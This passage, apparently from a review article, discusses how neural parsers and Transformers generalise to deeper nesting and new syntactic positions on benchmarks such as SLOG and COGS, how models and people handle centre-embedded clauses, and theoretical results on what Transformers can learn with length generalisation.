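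For "The cake on the plate burned", "apply" puts the plate into a slot in the piece for "on", and "modify" attaches the result to the cake. The combined piece still counts as a cake, so "apply" can put it into the slot of "burned" just as it would an unmodified cake. The operations don't depend on whether the noun is a subject or an object, or on how many modifiers it has.

The operations give the right formula only if the network selects the right pieces and combinations. AM-Parser scored at least 99.5% on all six depth categories but only 57.6% on subjects with prepositional phrases, because the training data contained no such subjects. It also failed on every question like "What did Liam say that the bear painted?". In these questions, the link from "painted" to "what" crosses another link, and this version of the parser cannot produce crossing links. Another version that can produce them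 got 36% of these questions right but did worse on most other categories.

Wei makes a fair point that 70.8% and 40.6% are not comparable as measures of learning, because AM-Parser's designers gave it the rules for combining meanings, while a Transformer has to learn them. Wei also claims that these rules are the part of the task that is too hard for a single pass. That doesn't follow for this test, which requires the formula behind a sentence, not its truth value.

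The gap also depends on the notation. In the version without variables, T5 scored 72.7% overall and LLaMA 71.3%. On subjects with prepositional phrases, T5 scored 73.2%, up from 0.8% with variables, and LLaMA scored 93.4%, up from 28.9%. The variable-free notation writes a modifier inside the brackets of its noun, so the model never has to choose the number that identifies the right noun. Li and colleagues warn against directly comparing scores across the two notations.

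The small Transformer stayed at 0.2% on these subjects even in the variable-free notation. The success of T5 and LLaMA shows that a model can interpret a sentence correctly and still fail to write the answer in a given notation. It is not evidence that a model can generalise from modified objects to modified subjects on its own, because the text used to pretrain T5 and LLaMA presumably contained many modified subjects. Pretraining can also teach some structure directly. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) first trained T5 to transform the syntax of sentences. Two versions of this method raised its accuracy on deep centre embedding, in the variable-free notation, by 8 and 14 points.

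### The direction in which phrases combine

Two papers from 2026 attribute many of the remaining failures to direction, meaning the side on which one phrase combines with another. Both use types from Combinatory Categorial Grammar, a theory in which each word's type specifies which phrases the word combines with and on which side. The type of "chased" is (S\NP)/NP. The "/NP" means the verb first takes a noun phrase on its right, and the "\NP" means it then takes one on its left to form a sentence, S.

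Wei (2026), in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, gives "The dog chased the cat beside a car" as an example. After removing "the" and "a", the parser combines neighbouring pieces:

| Step | Left piece | Right piece | Result | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | beside | car | Modifier | None |
| 2 | cat | beside car | Noun phrase | The car modifies the cat |
| 3 | chased | cat beside car | Verb phrase | The cat is the theme |
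| 4 | dog | chased cat beside car | Sentence | The dog is the agent |

In "The cat beside a car ran", the first two steps are the same, but the modified noun phrase then combines with a verb on its right instead of its left. According to Wei, a system that learns its rules from examples needs examples of this combination before it can make it.

*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) tests a system that replaces each word's BERT vector with one of 32 codes. Every position then repeatedly updates its state using the same learned rule, which takes in its current state and those of its two neighbours. The training data include the types at the beginning and end of a correct parse, but the system has to learn how to combine them. It scored 67.3% overall and 100% on all six depth categories, but 0% on subjects with prepositional phrases.

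A system can combine phrases well enough to handle twelve levels of nesting and still fail on a single modifier in a new position. Attraction errors on modified subjects are therefore not a reliable sign of a flat representation.

The other system, from the paper on directionality, has 37 hand-written rules for combining types, and a small network only has to predict the type of each word. The table compares the systems on some of the categories.

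| Category | T5 | AM-Parser | Learned rules | Hand-written directed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, depth 5–12 | 16.6% | 100% | 100% | 94.3% |
| Embedded clauses, depth 5–12 | 5.3% | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Centre embedding, depth 5–12 | 0% | 99.5% | 100% | 80.6% |
| Subject with prepositional phrase | 0.8% | 57.6% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Subject with relative clause | 0.2% | 55.8% | 4.7% | 61.9% |
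| Relative clause with missing recipient | 0% | 0% | 100% | 96.9% |
| All 17 categories | 40.6% | 70.8% | 67.3% | 75.9% |

Wei argues that if direction is what matters, directed rules should help with new positions and make no difference to depth. AM-Parser's operations have no direction. The system with directed rules scored an average of 29.9 points higher than AM-Parser on five categories that involve position, and an average of 31.9 points lower on the six depth categories.

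The loss is a problem for this argument. If direction is irrelevant to depth, the two systems should score about the same on the depth categories. The 32-point difference means that something else separates them, which could also affect the position categories. Wei acknowledges that the systems differ in their training, decoders and number of types, and that no experiment can remove direction from the grammar while leaving the rest intact.

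Most of the lost accuracy comes from embedded clauses, where accuracy in individual runs ranged from 0% to 99.6%. The hand-written rules are the same in every run, so the variation must come from the network that predicts the types. Replacing BERT with a larger encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large, raised accuracy on the deeper clauses from 17.7% to 64.8% and the overall score to 90.7%, but two other large encoders lowered the overall score to about 70%.

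The gain is also uneven. About two thirds of it comes from relative clauses with a missing recipient, as in "the cat that Emma gave a cake to", where AM-Parser scored zero. Li and colleagues had explained that failure without mentioning direction. They suggested that the graph pieces AM-Parser needs for these clauses are rare in the training set, and that the network seems too sensitive to how often it has seen a piece. Without this category, the average gain is 13 points, most of it on subjects with prepositional phrases.

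Both of Wei's papers also state, incorrectly, that the training set contains no relative clauses or questions. Li and colleagues included both. Wei explains the learned system's failure on questions like "What did Emma give to the cat?" by saying that no verb in training loses its object in a question, but "see" does in the training sentence "What did Emma see?" The difficulty must be narrower, such as the absence of training questions with verbs like "give".

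The centre-embedding categories raise a similar doubt about modified subjects. In the training sentence "Eva saw the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased", "the horse" is modified by a relative clause and is the subject of "chased", which is on its right. The training data therefore includes modified noun phrases that combine with a verb on their right, and the learned system handles such sentences perfectly up to depth twelve. Direction alone cannot explain why it fails on modified subjects in main clauses, which are absent from the training data.

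Even in main clauses, the failure is not complete. The 4.7% in the table is 47 sentences, such as "The girl that the duck broke hoped that a cake was burned". Wei sets these aside, saying that the relative clause belongs to the embedded clause. But "that the duck broke" describes the girl, the subject of the main verb "hoped", so these sentences are exceptions to the account.

Comparing Wei's two systems with each other gives clearer evidence than comparing either with AM-Parser, because Wei's systems both use BERT and nearly the same directed types. On subjects with prepositional phrases, the system with hand-written rules scored 92.8% and the one that had to learn its rules scored 0%. Directed types are evidently not enough for this generalisation, and the hand-written rules seem to supply what is missing. On deeper clauses, however, the system with hand-written rules scored 17.7% and the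 one with learned rules scored 100%. Hand-written rules can apply at every depth, but they are of little use if the network before them assigns the wrong types to the words.

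## Centre-embedded clauses in language models and in people

T5 failed on all of SLOG's sentences with five to twelve levels of centre embedding. People would probably do little better, because most of them have trouble with three levels. Linguists still credit people with knowing the rule behind such sentences and attribute the trouble to limited memory. Whether to judge a language model the same way depends on what it takes to process these sentences, and on whether researchers test models and people under similar conditions.

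### Subjects waiting for their verbs

These sentences add one nested clause at a time:

- Depth one: The mouse that the cat bit ran.
- Depth two: The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit ran.
- Depth three: The mouse that the cat that the dog that the boy owned chased bit ran.

At depth three, the reader meets four subjects before the first verb. For each verb, the table lists the subjects that still have no verb when the reader reaches it.

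| Verb | Subjects still waiting | Its subject | Its object |
|---|---|---|---|
| owned | mouse, cat, dog, boy | boy | dog |
| chased | mouse, cat, dog | dog | cat |
| bit | mouse, cat | cat | mouse |
| ran | mouse | mouse | None |

The first verb is "chased" in the sentence of depth two and "bit" in the sentence of depth one. The load is greatest at the first verb, and each further level adds one subject to it. Every noun except the boy also has two roles. For example, the dog is the object of "owned", but the reader must still remember it as the subject of "chased".

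The same fifteen words can describe the same four events as a chain: "The boy owned the dog that chased the cat that bit the mouse that ran." This sentence has the same recursion depth, with three relative clauses, each inside the one before, but the reader never has to remember more than one subject before reaching its verb. A reader who understands only the chain therefore has trouble because of the number of subjects to remember at once, rather than because of the depth itself.

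Many tests give a language model the opening of a centre-embedded sentence and compare the probabilities of two possible next verbs. The model makes this choice in a single pass over the text so far, whether it or the experimenter wrote that text. The decoder loop helps only if the model is allowed to write out an analysis, such as "the boy owned the dog, the dog chased the cat", and read it before choosing. In principle the model should not need this, because a single pass can find a verb's subject by counting depth, as it does for brackets. These tests therefore mostly measure whether the model has learned to do so.

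### Agreement inside a nested clause

In "The keys that the man holds are", the verb "holds" must agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". A model makes an error if it gives "hold" a higher probability than "holds", and guessing would be wrong half the time.

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, used agreement to compare a recurrent network trained on Italian text with Italian speakers. In an earlier English network, only two of 1,300 units had carried a subject's number past other nouns, one for singular subjects and one for plural. Other units kept only the number of the latest noun. Such a network should fail when two subjects are waiting and another noun separates the inner subject from its verb. The experiment varied both conditions, as in these English equivalents:

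| | Inner subject next to its verb | Another noun in between |
|---|---|---|
| One clause after the other | The boy says that the daughter loves ... | The boy says that the daughter near the woman loves ... |
| One clause inside the other | The boy who the daughter loves knows ... | The boy who the daughter near the woman loves knows ... |

The Italian network made almost no errors when one clause followed the other, even with a noun in between. In the bottom right case, it got the inner verb wrong more than half the time when the two subjects differed in number. People also made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, even though the outer subject is further from its verb. However, they stayed above chance. The two error rates measure slightly different things, because the network had to choose a verb form, while people had to notice a wrong one in a sentence they read.

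A Transformer has no such bottleneck, since attention can reach the vector of every earlier noun. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, while RoBERTa uses the words on both sides of a gap. On sentences like "The keys that the man holds are", the GPT-2 models made almost no errors on the inner verb ("holds") and had error rates of at most 20% on the outer one ("are").

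Adding the three words "near the cabinets" made all four GPT-2 models choose "hold" more often than "holds" in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", where the singular subject "man" stands between two plural nouns. The RoBERTa models failed on this sentence pattern and on its reverse, "The key that the men near the cabinet hold". All the GPT-2 models stayed above chance on the outer verb, even though its subject is further away, so distance alone does not explain the failure. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that Transformers' syntactic processing is brittle compared with people's.

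The result provides little evidence about recursion depth, because both kinds of sentence have one nested clause. The longer sentences add a modifier with a misleading noun, so the failure resembles the attraction errors on COGS. A general preference for plural verbs may also contribute, since the GPT-2 models made more errors on singular subjects throughout. English plural verbs have the same form as the infinitive, which makes that form more common in text. But a preference for plurals can't explain why RoBERTa failed in both directions. The experiment also left out sentences in which one clause follows the other, although results on those sentences had shown that nesting mattered for the recurrent network.

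### Practice for people and examples for models

Andrew Lampinen objected that the comparison with people was unfair. As *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts, the Italian speakers had received instructions, examples and feedback, whereas the models saw each test sentence without context. Lampinen repeated the test with Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, in versions with 7 and 70 billion parameters. He put two or eight example sentences before each test sentence.

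According to Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, the smaller model did at least as well as people when given two examples in the prompt, and better than them on the more complex nesting. The larger model beat people on almost all the nested structures, and eight examples improved both models significantly. Even the two-example prompt contained less information than the instructions given to people. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people seemed to be near chance on the first few difficult sentences they saw, even after their training.

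Two example sentences cannot teach a model English agreement. Chinchilla must have learned it from its training text, and the examples probably just showed it what kind of text to expect. Some of the improvement over GPT-2 may come from Chinchilla's size and training, but size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 is larger than either version of Chinchilla and did no better than chance on the same kind of sentence without examples.

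The examples lengthen the text but add no layers or written analysis, so Chinchilla still chose each verb in a single pass. GPT-2's failures are therefore not evidence of a limit on what a single pass can do with these sentences. They do show that a model can have an ability and not use it unless prompted to.

### Answers with and without written reasoning

In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) tested newer models at depths one to six. Their test, CenterBench, consists of questions about 360 sentences, half of them implausible. A model can guess who meowed in "The cat that the dog chased meowed" without analysing the sentence, but guessing this way doesn't help it identify who delivered mail in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail".

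Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions with and without written reasoning. The instructions were to give a short answer with no explanation, so without reasoning a model had to produce the first word of its answer in a single pass. The table gives accuracy on implausible sentences for the easiest questions, such as "What did the waiter do?" and "Who seated the waiter?"

| Depth | Claude, answer only | Claude, with reasoning | Gemini, answer only | Gemini, with reasoning |
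|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 88.3% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 93.4% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 66.9% | 93.4% | 54.2% | 83.4% |
| 4 | 53.0% | 93.4% | 37.3% | 74.7% |
| 5 | 51.0% | 93.1% | 32.5% | 71.7% |
| 6 | 43.0% | 91.9% | 32.7% | 69.0% |

This is strong evidence that intermediate tokens help with centre embedding, especially for Claude, whose accuracy hardly fell with depth when it could write them. DeepSeek's models showed the same pattern. At depth three, DeepSeek-V3 got 48.9% of these questions right without reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 got 90.9% with it, though the two models were trained separately.

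Reasoning also made Gemini less accurate at depth one, and Claude and DeepSeek sometimes counted the nouns in a sentence correctly but then abandoned the correct answer as they continued reasoning. Output length also varied widely. On one question about an implausible sentence, Claude wrote 601 tokens and DeepSeek 3,498 before answering correctly, while Gemini did not name anyone.

Plausibility made a large difference when the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. At depth six, Claude's answer-only accuracy on the easiest questions was 80.9% for plausible sentences and 43.0% for implausible ones. With written reasoning, the gap shrank to less than three percentage points. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models increasingly replace syntactic analysis with familiar associations as nesting gets deeper.

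That reading is reasonable, but the two sets of sentences differ in more than plausibility. GPT-4 wrote the plausible ones, and a program assembled the others from verbs such as "took food orders from" and "ruled against", which make it harder to see where one verb ends and the next begins. Sentences also get longer with depth, from seven words at depth one to 27 at depth six when each noun and verb is a single word. A chain made from the same words would be a useful control.

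The hardest questions are less informative about syntax. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", one question is what series of events led to the dog's action. The expected answer is that the mailman startled the dog, but the sentence doesn't state that one event caused the other. Claude's answer-only accuracy on such questions was about 50% even at depth one, so depth can't be the main difficulty. With reasoning, Claude reached about 60% at depth six. Madhusudan and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to fundamental limits on processing structure, but the high scores on the easy questions make that unlikely.

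Newer models have replaced all of these, and no comparable test of 2026 models seems to have appeared. The scores are useful as evidence about written reasoning, but they don't measure what current models can do.

### How deep people go

Writers rarely nest clauses deeply. Lakretz and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Fred Karlsson for a usual maximum of two levels in natural text, while Wei cites the same study for the claim that recursion depth rarely exceeds five. The lower figure is more relevant here because Karlsson studied centre-embedded clauses, and chains of phrases can easily go deeper. A pretrained model has therefore probably seen few sentences with three levels of centre embedding, although nobody has counted them in the training text of the models above.

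Centre-embedded sentences can be so hard that people often find an ungrammatical version acceptable, as *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions* (2026) notes. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased ran" has three subjects and only two verbs, but a reader may not notice that "the cat" has no verb. Psychologists call this a structural forgetting illusion.

Madhusudan and colleagues also gave their questions to 24 volunteers, each of whom saw a single sentence. On plausible sentences, people got 83% of answers right at depth one, 67% at depth two, 39% at depth three and 72% at depth four. Each figure is based on three people answering six questions about one sentence. The rise from depth three to depth four, from 7 to 13 correct answers out of 18, probably reflects the choice of sentences and people. Claude's answer-only scores on plausible sentences, averaged over all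 question types, were 61% at depth three and 58% at depth four. The human sample is too small to establish whether people or Claude did better.

### Knowing the rule and having room to apply it

Linguists use "competence" for knowledge of a language's rules and "performance" for the use of that knowledge under limits of memory and attention. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) explains why the distinction suits centre embedding. Sentences become less acceptable with each level of nesting, and they can improve when the innermost subject is a pronoun, as in "The mouse that the cat that I chased bit ran". Limited memory can account for both facts, but a grammatical ban on nesting beyond some low depth would make sentences unacceptable all at once at that depth, whether or not the innermost subject was a pronoun.

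The same paper argues that language models don't explain this pattern well, because they do not separate competence from performance. The CenterBench results suggest that a similar distinction can apply to them. Claude's answer-only accuracy also fell gradually with depth, but with the same weights it recovered most of the loss when it could write before answering. Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same kind of argument about people with pencil and paper.

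People and Transformers have different limits on centre-embedding. People lose track of earlier words, while a Transformer can still attend to every word in its context. Lappin reports that Oh and Linzen (2025) attribute the models' advantage over people on most linguistic tasks to this access. A model that fails on a 27-word sentence can still attend to the first noun. It probably fails because training gave it a way of matching nouns with verbs that works in a single pass only when the nesting is shallow.

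Another objection in the same paper, and a harder one to answer, is that a probability alone can't express the difference between a sentence that is correct but unlikely, as with deep centre embedding, and one that is incorrect but likely, as with "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". People can recognise this difference. Wang found in *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models* that GPT-2 and Gemma 2 distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical centre-embedded sentences by probability but did not reproduce people's categorical judgements.

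Comparing two verbs after the same opening reduces the problem, because both versions contain the same rare structure. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes openings like "The report that the senators that the journalist interviewed criticised", followed by "was" or "were". "Was" is correct because it agrees with "report". Varying which nouns are plural and how many clauses are embedded would show whether errors depend on depth or on the grammatical number of a competing noun.

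At depth twelve, a reader of a centre-embedded sentence must hold thirteen subjects in memory on reaching the first verb. A model that answers wrongly may lack the rule, or it may lack the memory to apply it. Letting the model write before it answers helps to distinguish these explanations, and so does testing it on a chain of the same length and depth. Limited memory is unlikely to explain failures on chains, such as the nested prepositional phrases in COGS, because a chain of twelve doesn't require holding more nouns in memory than a chain of two.

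SLOG tests up to depth twelve in order to measure competence rather than imitate human limits. Wei adds that the rule itself gives no reason to stop at twelve. This is true, but every physical system has finite memory and will fail at some depth. People do too, yet they know the grammar of English, so failure at some depth does not show that a system lacks the rule.

### Whether models and people should meet the same standard

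Whether a model should be held to human accuracy depends on the purpose of the comparison. A model meant to explain how people read should have trouble where they do, and should accept some sentences with a missing verb, so near-perfect accuracy at depth six would count against it. Human accuracy is the wrong standard for testing whether a model has learned the rule, because a model could match people on centre embedding without knowing the rule. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes a study in which models came close to perfect scores on most grammatical phenomena but not on centre embedding, where people were near chance too.

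For either purpose, people and models need comparable instructions and practice, as Lampinen argued, and comparable opportunity to work through a sentence. The conditions are not comparable if a person may reread the sentence and take notes while a model must answer at once. High scores also need checking, because a model may reach them through a shortcut such as relying on plausibility.

Attributing a model's failures to a performance limit, as we do with people's, requires similar evidence. Without that requirement, any failure could be explained this way. Claude's recovery at depth six is such evidence. There is none so far for T5's score of zero on SLOG, because T5 wrote only the logical form and had no chance to work out the sentence first.

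## Whether training on shallow examples can yield a rule for every depth

Training examples always stop at some depth, so a model that learns a rule for every depth must generalise beyond them. Experiments can show how far a trained model gets, but they cannot test every depth. Since 2024, several papers have developed a theory of learning that covers all depths. It predicts that a Transformer can learn some kinds of unlimited nesting from short examples. It predicts failure on nested formulas of true and false, even if the model writes intermediate tokens.

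### An idealised learner

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* describes training as choosing one Transformer for each length n. The learner receives the correct outputs for every input of up to n/2 tokens. From all Transformers that can read n tokens, it picks one that reproduces these outputs exactly and has close to the lowest possible penalty. The penalty rises with the number of layers and heads, the precision of the numbers, the size of the weights, and how much attention depends on exact positions that are far apart. The learner generalises if the chosen Transformer is also correct on inputs of up to n tokens.

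The learner is sure to succeed once its training inputs reach a certain length, provided that a single algorithm with a fixed number of layers and a restricted use of positions solves the task at every length. The proof works because Transformers below a given penalty can carry out only finitely many such algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some input, and the learner discards it once the training inputs are long enough to include that mistake, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

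This learner is given every input up to a certain length and fits them all perfectly, whereas real training runs gradient descent on a sample and may fail to find a perfect fit. The theorem also doesn't estimate how large that length must be for the learner to succeed.

### Programs that count

C-RASP, short for Counting RASP, is a language for writing down algorithms that this learner can find. A program can check which symbol is at a position and count the positions so far that meet a condition. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". A version for Transformers with position encodings can look a fixed number of places back and use repeating patterns, such as every second position. Three lines are enough for one type of bracket:

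| Name | Value at each position |
|---|---|
| Depth | Number of "(" so far, minus number of ")" so far |
| Error | Depth is below zero |
| Balanced | No errors so far, and depth is zero |

In "())(", the depth runs 1, 0, −1, 0. It ends at zero, but the negative depth at the third position is an error, so the string is not balanced. The program works at every depth, so the idealised learner can acquire a rule for unlimited nesting from strings of limited length.

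But its training data include every string of up to n/2 tokens, no matter how deeply nested, so depth grows along with length. The guarantee does not cover a training set of long strings with shallow nesting. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) give a similar program that also requires brackets to nest at most four deep. If no training string goes deeper, both programs fit the data perfectly, so the learner's choice depends only on the penalty. The theorem does not determine which rule it will pick.

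Some simple tasks have no C-RASP program. One is finding the most recent non-blank symbol, because counts do not record which match came last. Others are parity, adding long numbers, and copying a string with repeated parts. *A Formal Framework* tested the theory on 17 regular languages, training small Transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing them on strings of 101 to 150. The Transformers succeeded on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four.

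### Why writing more tokens may not help

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, extended the theory to models that write intermediate tokens. In their version, a program has a condition for each token it can write, and exactly one of these conditions holds after any text.

This makes parity learnable. For the input 1101, the model writes E (even), O (odd), E, O, alternating until it has written one more letter than the input has ones. The last letter is the answer. The program only has to compare two counts and look at the latest token. In the more obvious format, the model writes the running parity after every bit, so it has to find the right bit at each step, and there is no general way to find a position by counting.

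The main negative result applies to models with any fixed, finite set of tokens and standard position encodings. However many intermediate tokens such a model writes, every problem it can solve by following a C-RASP program is in TC0, the class that already limits a single pass.

To see why, suppose Alice has the input, and Bob has to write the intermediate tokens and the answer without seeing it. The program uses the input almost only through counts, so Alice can send Bob the final value of each count, plus a few values from just before the end, and this message determines everything he writes. If the program has three counts and the input has 1,000 symbols, there are about a billion possible sets of final values, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of zeros and ones. A circuit can therefore compute the counts and look up the answer in a table with one entry per possible message. This takes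 constant depth, and the table grows only as a fixed power of the input length.

The earlier proofs that a decoder can solve problems outside TC0 by writing intermediate tokens remain correct, but they rely on weights set by hand. For instance, Merrill and Sabharwal's decoder rebuilds a Turing machine's tape by finding the latest visit to a cell, which C-RASP cannot do.

### Signposts and records of changes

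Kraus and colleagues also found a way round the limit. They give each input symbol its own label, called a signpost token, from an unlimited supply. The model only has to recognise whether two labels are identical or consecutive. During training the labels start from a random point in the list, so training also covers the labels that longer inputs will need.

Labels let the model find a given cell of a Turing machine's tape, but it still needs the cell's latest content. Kraus and colleagues therefore have the model record changes instead of values. Suppose a cell starts with 0 and its recorded changes are "0 to 1", "1 to 0" and "0 to 1". Two changes lead to 1 and one leads away from it, so the cell now contains 1. The order doesn't matter, so the model only has to count the changes of each kind. With labels and records of changes, an idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine.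 Simulating each step of a one-tape machine takes four tokens.

Writing the labels as ordinary numerals would not work for inputs of unlimited length, because numerals use only ten digits and the negative result covers every finite set of tokens. A real model can read only a limited number of tokens, N, so it needs at most about N/2 labels.

Kraus and colleagues tested these ideas on six-layer networks with 25 million parameters, training them on inputs of up to 30 elements and testing them on inputs of up to 60. On parity, models that recorded only changes generalised well to twice the training length, while those that wrote the running parity failed. On tracking five objects through a series of swaps, labels extended good performance to 1.7 times the training length, and adding records of changes improved it further. When the training inputs had up to 50 swaps, only one run generalised.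 These results come from the best three runs for each format, chosen with validation data that included longer inputs, so they show what training can produce but not how often it does so.

Labels also clearly improved generalisation on true/false formulas. There, however, the input supplied more than labels. For "false or not (false and true)", it contained the information in the first three columns:

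| Label | Part of the formula | Labels of its inputs | Value the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | None | False |
| 1 | false | None | False |
| 2 | true | None | True |
| 3 | and | 1, 2 | False |
| 4 | not | 3 | True |
| 5 | or | 0, 4 | True |

The labels follow the order of evaluation, and each operator comes with the labels of its inputs, so the model never has to work out which parts belong together. The experiment is evidence that a model can learn to evaluate longer formulas than it has seen, but it does not test whether the model can analyse deeper nesting. A formula's length here is the number of its constants and operators, so depth was not controlled separately.

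### Why two theorems seem to disagree

Jiang and colleagues showed that decoders with softmax attention can simulate every Turing machine. They also proved that a Transformer can learn to do this, in nearly the same idealised sense. These results rest on different assumptions from the limit to TC0, so they do not contradict it.

| Tokens | Position encoding | Inputs | What is learnable with intermediate tokens |
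|---|---|---|---|
| Finite set | None | Only the number of each symbol matters | Everything that a computer can solve |
| Finite set | None or standard | Any | Only problems in TC0 |
| Finite set | A special relative encoding | Any | Everything that a computer can solve |
| Unlimited labels | Standard | Any | Everything that a computer can solve |

Some questions about strings of a single repeated symbol are in TC0 even though a computer would take enormously long to decide them. TC0 allows a different circuit for each input length, and there is only one string of 1,000 a's, so the circuit for that length can have the answer built in. A model that has to find the answer itself would still need a very long computation.

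The special encoding depends on the binary digits of each position. For each symbol in turn, the model adds dummy tokens until the length of the text, written in binary, encodes where that symbol occurs in the input. Together, these lengths represent the whole input as counts, which the model can then compute with by adding and subtracting. An input of 20 symbols requires at least two million dummy tokens, so the construction proves that the task is possible but is impractical.

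Jiang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 100 symbols for five arithmetic tasks, such as recognising prime numbers. When numbers were written as repeated symbols, models without any position encoding were at least 99.7% accurate on inputs of up to 300 symbols. When numbers were written in binary, models with the special encoding were 100% accurate, while those without it were 64% to 95% accurate at the training lengths and less than 1% accurate on longer inputs.

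According to Kraus and colleagues, nobody has yet trained a language model with this encoding. They expect the limit to TC0 to hold for RoPE and ALiBi, two established ways of encoding relative positions.

### How long the training examples must be

Even if a rule is learnable, a developer would want to know how long the training strings need to be. Suppose the rule has a C-RASP program of at most a certain size. There are finitely many such programs, so there is some length such that any two programs computing different rules disagree on at least one string up to that length. Training on every string up to that length would identify the rule. However, Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute this length, or even an upper limit for it, from the size of the program. This holds even for programs with two layers of counting, such as the bracket program above.

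In their proof, Yang and colleagues construct a program for any polynomial equation in whole numbers. The program accepts a string only if the counts of its letters solve the equation. For x + y = z, it checks that the number of x's plus the number of y's equals the number of z's. Multiplication requires a more elaborate pattern of repeated blocks. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string.

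A computable limit on length would therefore make it possible to decide whether each such equation has a solution. One could run the program on every string up to the limit, and if it rejected them all, the equation would have no solution. But Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide this for all these equations, so there is no computable limit.

This is the worst case, and many rules need only short examples. For programs with one layer of counting, earlier work found a limit on the example length needed that grows only as a fixed power of the largest constant in the program.

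The training length needed also has a limit for networks that round the numbers inside attention to a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. This limit grows exponentially with the size of the network. A one-layer network with p bits of precision can check whether a string contains at least 2ᵖ a's. With 16 bits, the threshold is 65,536, so no shorter string would distinguish this network from one that always answers no. However, such networks cannot count arbitrarily high, so none of them has a rule for brackets at every depth. No general method can compute a sufficient training length for the networks that can have such a rule.

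### Wei's argument that Transformers cannot learn the rule

In *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, Wei combines the result of Kraus and colleagues with the hardness of nested formulas. The argument has five premises:

- **Every depth.** Structural generalisation means correctly evaluating every expression that a finite set of rules can build.
- **Learning.** The interesting question is whether a system can acquire this ability from finite data. A compiler has it, but only because a programmer wrote in the rules.
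- **Meaning.** Evaluating the meanings of sentences includes deciding whether nested sentences with "and", "or" and "not" are true, which is as hard as any problem in NC1.
- **The limit on learning.** With finitely many tokens and standard position encodings, a Transformer can learn with length generalisation only problems in TC0.
- **The separation.** NC1 is larger than TC0.

Wei concludes that no such Transformer can learn structural generalisation, whether or not it writes intermediate tokens.

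Nobody has proved the separation, but the argument can do without it. Jiang and colleagues showed that a C-RASP program with intermediate tokens can recognise a language only if, for each n, some machine can recognise its strings of up to n symbols with a number of states that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The states correspond to the possible values of the counts. Wei's nested sentences require many more states. Consider this one:

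either it is not the case that either both true and true or false or false

The example sentence opens with two blocks, "either it is not the case that" and "either both true and". An opening of 100 blocks, each of either kind, can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms. All of them can be completed grammatically in the same ways, with "true" followed by 100 phrases that are each "or true" or "or false".

For any two different openings, some continuation makes one sentence true and the other false. This continuation makes the part just inside the first differing block true, so that block gives false if it contains "not" and true otherwise. Using "or false" at every level further out carries the difference to the final answer. A machine must therefore reach a different state after each opening, which means the number of states doubles with every block and eventually exceeds any fixed power of the sentence length.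 So C-RASP programs fail on these sentences even if TC0 and NC1 turn out to be the same.

The demand for correctness at every depth is more open to dispute. Wei says that a compiler meets it perfectly, which is true only if the definition ignores memory limits. The definition should then arguably allow for a Transformer's limits too. For example, it could depend on whether more layers or more precise numbers would extend the same rule to greater depths.

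The theorem also leaves open how soon failure occurs. Kraus and colleagues proved that generalisation fails at some test lengths, but these may be any multiple of the training length. A model trained on formulas of depth two that succeeded up to depth 1,000 would be consistent with their result, even though it would be a remarkable success by the standard of any existing test.

The limit on learning holds for an idealised learner, and Kraus and colleagues write only that Transformers will "likely" generalise within TC0. Gradient descent does not have the idealised learner's penalty built in and could in principle do better, although the experiments so far mostly agree with the theory. The limit also does not cover looped Transformers, as Wei acknowledges. Wei rejects signposts because an unlimited set of tokens is not a finite means of expression. That objection does not apply to the special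 encoding of Jiang and colleagues, which uses a finite set of tokens.

Wei attributes the limit to each step passing only about log n bits to the next, and suggests feeding back vectors as a possible remedy. In the proof, however, the entire series of intermediate tokens can carry only about log n bits of information about the input. A model that still used the input only through counts would gain little from passing on more at each step.

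Wei leaves open which sentences in COGS and SLOG are as hard as nested formulas. The nested phrases and clauses in COGS are not as hard, because the task is to write a logical form and a model can find the links by counting. The theory still predicts failure on extremely deep phrases, because the logical form lists the nouns in order and copying a long string with repetitions is impossible in C-RASP, even with intermediate tokens. A long enough chain of phrases has to repeat some nouns because the vocabulary is finite.

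At depth twelve, a chain has only thirteen nouns and need not repeat any. The idealised learner can master copying without repetition. Neither kind of difficulty explains why Kim and Linzen's Transformers already failed at depth three.

### What finite tests and other evidence can establish

Wei uses "mirage" for a function that passes a finite test but fails at greater depth. Every finite test has a mirage if functions can be of any size. Yang and colleagues' result on training length also applies to tests when size is limited. A finite set of strings is enough to tell the right rule from every wrong one among C-RASP programs up to a given size, but nobody can compute in general how long those strings must be.

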